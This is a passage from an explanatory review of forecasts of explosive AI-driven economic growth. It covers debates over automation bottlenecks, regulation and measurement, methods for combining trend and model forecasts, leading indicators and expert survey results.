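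The reviewers also agree that history alone doesn't settle the question. Benjamin Jones thought it hardly mattered whether growth had accelerated smoothly or in one jump, since neither pattern shows that 30% growth is achievable. Davidson found the ancient data too poor to choose between the two patterns.

Davidson found one piece of historical evidence that doesn't depend on estimates of ancient growth. Kremer compared five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, the order of their technology levels matched the order of their initial populations, as we would expect if more people produce more ideas. The chance of the two orders matching by luck is 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in size, climate, and native plants and animals, so population may not be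 the reason.

Finally, the reviewers agree that automation has much weaker effects if it remains partial, because the remaining tasks eventually hold growth back. Even when σ is 1, so that no task becomes an absolute bottleneck, explosive growth may still require a lot of automation. In one model that Davidson analysed, growth explodes only when capital's share of income exceeds 75% in both production and research. The share was about 40% and had risen by roughly five percentage points in 20 years. At that pace it would take 140 years to reach 75%, so explosive growth this century would require much faster automation than in the recent past.

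### Would AI take over every task?

Besiroglu saw no reason to expect that AI able to do almost everything would leave tasks for people. Each earlier machine automated a small part of production, and firms had to reorganise around it. A system with general abilities could take over many tasks at once, and investors would target whichever tasks were still expensive. He expected that once there was enough computing power to automate the first 20% of tasks, enough to automate 90% would be available no more than a few decades later.

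Trammell and Korinek add that such machines don't have to be cheap. In one of their models, firms start building robots that can fully replace workers when capital per worker exceeds α/(1 − α) times the cost of a robot, where α is capital's exponent. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, US capital per worker is about $424,000, so with α at 0.3, a robot that lasted as long as other equipment would already be worth building at almost $1 million. Rising wages would eventually justify an even higher price. The main obstacle is therefore that no machine can do everything a worker does.

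Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Much of what workers know isn't written down, and a robot might learn a job no faster than a human apprentice because it would have to gather the data at the same pace. People also pay for human company. They go to concerts although they can hear better performances on recordings, and many prefer to learn in person. Korinek has suggested that even after full automation, there could still be demand for people in childcare, sport, religion and the oversight of AI.

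Events since 2023 support Besiroglu on digital work. In 2021 Benjamin Jones wrote that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive functions. According to Chan and colleagues, AI now completes research tasks that take experts hours or days. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. But such work is unusually easy to automate, because it is digital and its results are often easy to measure. Progress there is therefore only weak evidence about how far AI can automate jobs like plumbing or nursing.

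### How much would the remaining tasks hold back output?

Benjamin Jones's main example was farming. In 2018 a single combine harvester in Illinois gathered 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet farming has shrunk from about half of US GDP to a couple of per cent, because food became cheap. Adding machines also does little to improve some automated tasks. Self-driving cars could replace every driver, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

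Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated a fourfold increase. The results differ because Davidson used an elasticity of substitution (σ) of two-thirds, while Jones's result implies a σ of about 0.37. Jones and Tonetti later used a baseline of 0.3, which supports Jones's lower figure. Neither calculation allows people to move from the automated tasks to the other half. If they could, and labour were the only input, the resulting income would be twice as high in both cases.

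Besiroglu claimed that output could rise by one or two orders of magnitude even if AI could never do a quarter of tasks. With people free to move and labour the only input, automating a share s of tasks multiplies output by at most

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

When s is 75%, output rises tenfold if σ is 0.4 and a hundredfold if σ is 0.7. If σ is 0.3, output rises about sevenfold. Growth would then average about 10% a year if the rise took 20 years, which is extraordinary but not explosive, and an unremarkable 2% a year if it took a century.

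The pace of automation therefore matters as much as its eventual extent. Clancy described an economy where machines take over 1% of tasks a year and each remaining task needs 1% more work to keep innovation going. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays constant, as it did through a century of automation. He saw little reason why automating cognitive work should differ, because firms have always had an incentive to remove bottlenecks. Besiroglu replied that past automation depended on engineers redesigning one process at a time, whereas AI's computing power can expand as fast as people invest in it. This is a convincing reason to expect faster automation of office work. Clancy's historical argument remains strong for physical work, because machines still have to be built and installed.

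### Regulation and organisational change

Erdil and Besiroglu treated regulation as a serious obstacle, but they doubted that governments could sustain it. Holding growth down would take lasting global coordination while the incentive to defect grew and training became cheaper. Besiroglu estimated that training costs fall by about 60% a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10,000 in ten years.

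Davidson thought one permissive country would be enough. Suppose a country with 5% of world output grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. It would produce half of world output after about 13 years, but world growth would still be only about 16% by then. The country would have to keep buying materials and selling its products abroad the whole time, so other governments would have years to interfere.

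Existing rules may matter more than new ones written for AI. Clancy listed drug trials, building permits and the licences that lawyers, doctors and plumbers need. Benjamin Jones expected professions and public-sector unions to defend their jobs. Davidson suggested that AI could do most of the work while a qualified person signed it off, but Jones pointed out that this person would then become the bottleneck.

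Organisations might be slow to change even without legal barriers. Davidson cites work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggesting that a technology's economic effects can lag decades behind what its most advanced versions can do. If AI follows that pattern, businesses will still be adapting to today's systems in the 2040s.

The best evidence against a strict organisational limit on growth is that people already manage businesses that grow by 30% a year. But these businesses can hire staff and buy equipment from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole cannot do. New companies built around AI could avoid much of the reorganisation that slows older ones, although they would still have to sell to older companies, hospitals and governments.

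### Materials and time

Clancy thought that shortages of materials such as rare-earth metals could limit some industries. Besiroglu answered that a resource can limit growth only if it is vital, hard to replace even with advanced technology, and so scarce that a huge effort couldn't increase its supply about tenfold. Rare-earth metals don't seem to meet all three conditions. Trammell and Korinek note that these metals occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so the supply depends mainly on having the energy to mine and refine them.

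Time is a more convincing limit, because crops take a season to grow and researchers have to wait for diseases to progress before they know whether a drug works. Benjamin Jones imagined an AI system that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories. Besiroglu thought that better-designed experiments, simulations and parallel trials could shorten many delays. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, although this would help less if each design depended on what the last one revealed. Davidson thought there was a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but admitted that he had spent very little time on the question.

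### What counts as output

The same future could count as explosive or not, depending on how statisticians measure it. Erdil and Besiroglu define output as what official agencies would measure under good conditions, with proper allowance for new products, which keeps the forecast comparable with past growth. But a product's contribution to measured growth depends on its share of spending. A product whose output doubles every year adds two percentage points to GDP growth when it makes up 2% of the economy, but only 0.2 points once its price has fallen so far that it makes up 0.2%.

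GDP can therefore miss much of what people care about. Conversable Economist suggests that better health from AI research could matter more than any effect on growth, and most of the value of extra years of life never appears in GDP. Davidson raised the opposite possibility, that statisticians might count what AI systems and robots consume. Output defined that way could grow by 30% a year for much longer than human consumption could. If a forecast doesn't specify what counts as output, it can't be clearly wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition is narrow, but it avoids this problem.

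### Trusting models outside their range

Clancy's most basic objection was to relying on the models at all. Economists choose simplifications that do little harm in the conditions a model was built for, and nobody knows which simplifications will fail under very different conditions. He accepted that the models point to faster growth, but not that they can show how much faster. Erdil and Besiroglu gave the same uncertainty about simplifications as a reason not to be too confident in their even odds.

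Besiroglu replied that doubt about models doesn't justify confidence in 2% growth. World growth has accelerated by similar factors before, and several East Asian economies have sustained double-digit growth while catching up with richer countries. He ended the debate by suggesting that any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable if advanced AI arrived. Clancy's 10–20% is below that range, partly because he gave more weight to the century in which US growth stayed near 2% despite electricity, modern chemistry and computers.

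Clancy also argued that the optimists' case undermines itself. If reasoning from models can't reliably predict a transformed economy, intelligence may be less powerful than they assume, and AI may change less than they expect. This argument is clever but only partly convincing, because AI workers could raise output by doing ordinary jobs in large numbers, which doesn't require predicting the distant future.

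## How can trends and models be combined in one forecast?

A forecaster who fully trusts neither a trend nor a growth model can use both. Epidemic forecasters routinely combine models, and in the COVID-19 contest the combined forecast was more reliable than any single model. The four main ways to combine them are to average the forecasts with fixed weights, to weight each model by how well it has performed, to use theory to guide a statistical fit, and to extend the trend in one input and use a growth model to calculate the effect on output.

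### Fixed weights

The simplest combination is a mixture, which gives each forecast a probability and keeps all of their outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts 80% on growth of 2% a year for thirty years and 20% on growth of 30% a year. The economy ends up either 1.8 times or about 2,620 times its present size. The median outcome is 1.8-fold, because that outcome has more than half the weight. The mean is

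0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 2,620 ≈ 525

so the expected economy is 525 times as large as today's, although neither forecast comes anywhere near that figure. The explosive outcome supplies 99.7% of the mean.

| Weight on 30% growth | Median outcome | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8-fold | 28-fold |
| 10% | 1.8-fold | 264-fold |
| 20% | 1.8-fold | 525-fold |
| 51% | 2,620-fold | 1,337-fold |

Because growth compounds, even a small weight on explosive growth dominates the mean. After thirty years, the explosive economy is about 1,400 times as large as the other one, so a 1% chance of it contributes more to the mean than the other 99%. The mean is also sensitive to the assumed rate of explosive growth. If that rate were 20% a year instead of 30%, the mean would fall from 525 to 49.

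The forecast also depends on whether the forecaster averages growth rates or outcomes. Averaging the two growth rates gives 7.6% a year, which makes the economy only nine times as large. Moll and Imas recommend starting from how rich people will be at some future date and working back to the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows at 16.6%. This is good advice for a mixture, because growing at the average rate doesn't produce the average outcome.

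The right summary depends on the decision. The mean suits someone whose gains are proportional to world output and who doesn't mind risk, such as an investor with a small stake in a fund that tracks the whole economy. Most people, though, value an extra dollar less as they get richer. If they value each doubling of income equally, this mixture is worth as much to them as guaranteed 7.8-fold growth. The median suits a planner who needs one number and loses the same amount for each dollar the guess is too high or too low. Anyone deciding whether to prepare for mass unemployment or a huge rise in electricity demand needs to know the probability of explosive growth, here 20%, and how quickly it would come. Whether the economy would eventually grow 500-fold or 2,620-fold hardly matters for that decision.

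Growth forecasts made for climate policy have combined a statistical model with expert judgement. A tonne of carbon dioxide does damage for centuries, so estimating its cost requires growth forecasts that extend equally far. Rennert, Prest, Pizer and co-authors (2021) started with a statistical model of income per person in 113 countries, fitted to data for 1900–2017, which generates 2,000 possible paths to the year 2300. They also interviewed ten growth economists and gave more weight to those who had done better on eleven test questions with known answers. They then blended the two sets of forecasts, giving the experts no weight in 2030, about 41% in 2100 and 100% from 2200. Finally, they assigned higher probabilities to the model's paths that agreed with this blend, without changing the paths themselves.

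In the resulting projections, average US growth slows from 1.7% in 2021 to 1.5% between 2030 and 2100 and to 1% after 2200, according to *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025). Rennert and colleagues report that the low-growth paths contribute substantially to the cost of carbon. Adrian Raftery, the statistician who worked on the population half of the projections, says in *Interview with Adrian Raftery* (2023) that studies using probabilistic methods put that cost at about $185 a ton, up from an earlier figure of $51. The projections are only one reason for the increase.

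This mixture is weak for forecasting AI because it probably leaves out explosive growth. Rennert and colleagues removed paths on which growth averages more than about 5% or less than about −1% a year through 2300, because no country has sustained such rates for so long. That rule excludes permanent explosive growth but not a brief burst, since a decade at 30% followed by 2% growth would average only 2.9%. But a model fitted to data since 1900 is very unlikely to generate such a decade, and reweighting can't add a path that isn't among the 2,000. Davidson's 30% chance of explosive growth comes from a mixture that includes theories predicting it, though he chose the weights by judgement.

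### Weights that follow success

Bayesian model averaging updates the weights as data arrive. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under one model / probability under the other)

Suppose the explosive model starts with the same 20% weight, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that both models' forecasts of next year's growth are normal distributions. The trend model's has a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the explosive model's has a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 3 points. Growth of 6% is about 3.7 times as probable under the explosive model as under the trend model, so observing it would raise the odds to 0.92 and the explosive model's weight to about 48%. Growth of 3% is only 0.3 times as probable under the explosive model, so observing it would lower the weight to about 7%.

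Changes this large from a single year of data can mislead. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021. The same calculation, applied to those two years, raises the weight on explosion from 20% to about 80% after the fall and to 94% after the recovery, though both the fall and the recovery were related to the pandemic. The fall counts in favour of explosion only because the explosive model has a wider spread, which makes any extreme year more probable. Comparing output with its previous peak, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, would avoid this error.

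A more serious problem is that the explosive models in the literature predict fast growth only after machines have taken over most work, so ordinary growth before then is hardly evidence against them. Suppose the explosive model gives only a 5% chance that automation is already widespread enough for fast growth, and otherwise makes the same forecast as the trend model. A year of 3% growth then lowers the explosive model's weight from 20% to 19.4%, and a year of 6% growth raises it to only 22%.

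The same reasoning applies to bets. Moll and Imas point to a bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Growth of 15% or more in any of those years would be strong evidence of an explosion. If growth stays below 15%, that would count against forecasts of a very early explosion but not against a model in which automation takes until 2045. A forecaster who holds such a model should therefore say in advance how much automation without faster growth would show that it is wrong, because otherwise the model could be defended after any number of years of ordinary growth.

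Past success can also be a poor guide when conditions change. In *Dynamic Prediction Pools*, Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2014) combined two macroeconomic models, only one of which included problems in credit markets. That model forecast better during financial distress and worse in calm periods. Ordinary Bayesian averaging assumes that one model is right throughout, so a long calm period can reduce the credit model's weight almost to nothing just before a crisis. They instead let the weights change over time. This worked because the data covered more than one episode of distress, but there are no data yet from an economy run by AI.

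### What would change before output does

Because explosive growth would appear late in gross world product (GWP) data, a forecaster can use earlier signs to update the forecast instead. Davidson expects data on AI itself to give the most warning, followed by data on information technology, then economy-wide figures such as wages and productivity, and finally GDP.

William Nordhaus ran tests of this kind, which Davidson summarises. Nordhaus asked what should happen to productivity, wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital if information technology were leading to explosive growth. Five of his seven tests on US data gave evidence against it. The other two gave evidence for it, but the trends were so slow that extending them puts the explosion at around 2100. Data for the information technology sector alone gave slightly more support for explosive growth, but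 still not within the next few decades. The data ended around 2014, before language models. Because of these tests, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but hardly changed it for the second half of the century.

Moll and Imas list conditions that would all have to hold for growth to reach double digits within 10 to 15 years, and most of them suggest something to measure. The table combines several of these conditions with the models in earlier sections.

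| Indicator | If growth stays near its trend | If an explosion is approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | close to its past average | several times higher, in physical work too |
| Share of spending on automated goods and services | shrinks as they get cheaper | holds steady or rises |
| Capital's share of income | changes slowly | rises for years without levelling off |
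| Progress per human researcher | keeps falling | rises quickly in many fields |

An indicator is useful only if the models give different predictions for it. Spending on data centres, the most visible sign of the AI boom, isn't very useful, because investors also spent heavily on computers and networks in the 1990s and explosive growth didn't follow. If a forecaster thought such a boom 90% likely under the explosive model and 60% likely under the trend model, seeing it would raise the weight on the explosive model only from 20% to 27%. Building data centres also adds to GDP whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) therefore measures AI's contribution to GDP purely as an accounting exercise, and says it is too early to assess the effects on productivity reliably.

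The latest data fit either model. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work finished in June, reports that investment in data centres has risen sharply and pushed up memory chip prices. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effect on productivity growth appears small so far, and the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. These findings would not justify a large change in the weights. The first figure in the table would be the most useful, but there are no official statistics for it.

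### Theory as a starting point for statistics

A forecaster can also combine theory and data inside one model. Macroeconomists do this with the DSGE-VAR, which joins a theoretical (DSGE) model to a statistical vector autoregression. *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2003) uses the theory as a prior, a starting belief that the data then revise. In effect, it fits the statistical model to real data plus artificial data simulated from the theory. With 100 quarters of real data and 50 of simulated data, for instance, the theory gets a third of the weight. More simulated data would bring the result closer to the theory.

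They tried several proportions and kept the one under which the observed data were most probable, a method explained in the documentation for Dynare, a program for estimating such models. Dynare can also estimate the proportion along with everything else. The combined model's forecasts were competitive with standard benchmarks. Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues (2004) applied the method to a much larger model in *On the Fit and Forecasting Performance of New-Keynesian Models* and varied how strictly the theory's restrictions held. If the data fit best when those restrictions are loose, the theory is missing something, and they concluded that this was still a concern.

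The method should suit growth forecasting, where data are scarce, but with so little data the estimate depends mostly on the prior. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues estimated λ, the exponent on research effort, at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. In an invented example, a theorist starts from a λ of 0.5, give or take 0.3. Weighting each figure by one over its squared error gives a combined estimate of about 0.6, with the prior supplying 88% of the weight. This estimate is mostly the theorist's opinion, though it looks like a finding from US data. The problem is worse for an economy in which AI does most of the work, because all of the data on that economy would be simulated.

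Roodman uses theory more loosely, only to suggest the form of the hyperbolic equation. Roodman also argues that a forecaster doesn't have to blend the two views formally, because the disagreement between them is often more useful than an average. Here, the disagreement leads the forecaster to ask what changed when growth stopped accelerating, a question that averaging the two forecasts, 2047 and "never", would hide.

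### Extending an input

The remaining method extends a trend in something that drives growth, then uses a mechanistic model to calculate the effect on output. Jones and Tonetti did this with the pace of automation, and Epoch AI's GATE model does something similar with investment in computing.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extends a trend in how quickly people finish tasks with AI help. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as those without it, and newer models cut the time per task by about 8% a year. At that rate, a task five years from now, at the midpoint of the decade, would take about 66% of the time it takes with current AI. The paper multiplies the resulting gain by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by labour's share of their cost, which gives productivity growth of about 20% over the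 decade, or 1.8% a year.

That is a large effect, but the paper states that the calculation keeps the mix of tasks in the economy fixed, ignores how wages and prices would respond, and omits any speed-up in research. The first two simplifications could make the estimate too high or too low. The third makes it too low if AI speeds up science, and means that the calculation could never produce explosive growth.

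The trend in computing prices can also be fed into a growth model. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest calculation, which ignores wear, an economy that saves 20% of its output can grow by 30% a year once an AI worker costs $15,000. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing as they assumed, that worker would have cost $150,000 in 2023. At Epoch AI's estimate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, the price would fall to $15,000 in about six years, around 2029. Epoch's range of 36% to 66% puts the date between 2027 and 2031. A tenfold underestimate of the computing needed would therefore delay the threshold by only about six years, provided the trend in chip prices continues. But this calculation estimates only when the computing would be affordable, and it is much less certain when software will be able to do the job.

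A forecaster can also fit the mechanistic part to other people's forecasts, but this brings in their assumptions without making them visible. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models AI's effect on technology with an equation in which ideas get harder to find, but sets the strength of the effect from published estimates of AI-driven productivity growth. It describes those estimates as generally conservative because they rely on historical data that mostly treat AI as one part of information technology. The size of the forecast effect therefore still depends largely on historical data, even though the equation is mechanistic.

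### What surveys say

Experts who are asked for a growth forecast mentally combine trends, models and everything else they know. Surveys of experts therefore also combine trends and models, although nobody can see how much weight the experts give to each.

The most detailed recent survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They forecast average US GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably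 as people do now. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5%, below the US average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. Standard growth models predict far more if machines can do nearly all work. The economists most often attributed the modest growth to slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason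 to expect little effect by 2030, but a much weaker reason to expect modest growth in the late 2040s, nearly two decades after the AI in the scenario arrives.

Karger and colleagues find that disagreement about long-run growth comes mostly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon it will exist. Clancy and Davidson also disagreed mostly about AI's economic effects.

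The medians also hide the tail, for the same reason as in the invented mixture. If nine forecasters put their 90th percentile at 4% and the tenth forecaster puts it at 30%, the median is still 4%. Karger and colleagues therefore also fitted a distribution to each person's answers and averaged these distributions. This raises the economists' 90th percentile for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario from 7.0% to 8.4%. The averaged distribution gives a 5% chance of growth above 10% in that scenario, and just under 1% overall. The AI experts' figures are about 10% and 1.4%. Karger and colleagues prefer the medians, citing evidence that they may be more accurate. That is reasonable for a central forecast, but the medians are the wrong numbers for deciding how much to prepare for explosive growth.

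Even the averaged distributions can't provide a mean for such a decision, because they stop at 10% and some experts forecast growth well above that. Participation was also low. Karger and colleagues approached 4,866 experts and kept 121 in the final sample. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region had little effect, but people who spend eight hours on a survey about AI may still differ from those who decline.

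The estimated probability of extreme growth can also depend on which distribution researchers fit to the experts' answers. The organisers of the 2018 survey that Davidson used fitted a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. Under that distribution, growth of 30% is about 25 standard deviations from the mean and so essentially impossible, although none of the experts had said it was.

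*AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a broader but vaguer poll that the Financial Times published on 18 October 2026. Of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity from AI over the next ten years. Economists who expect anything from an extra half a percentage point of growth a year to explosive growth could agree with that.
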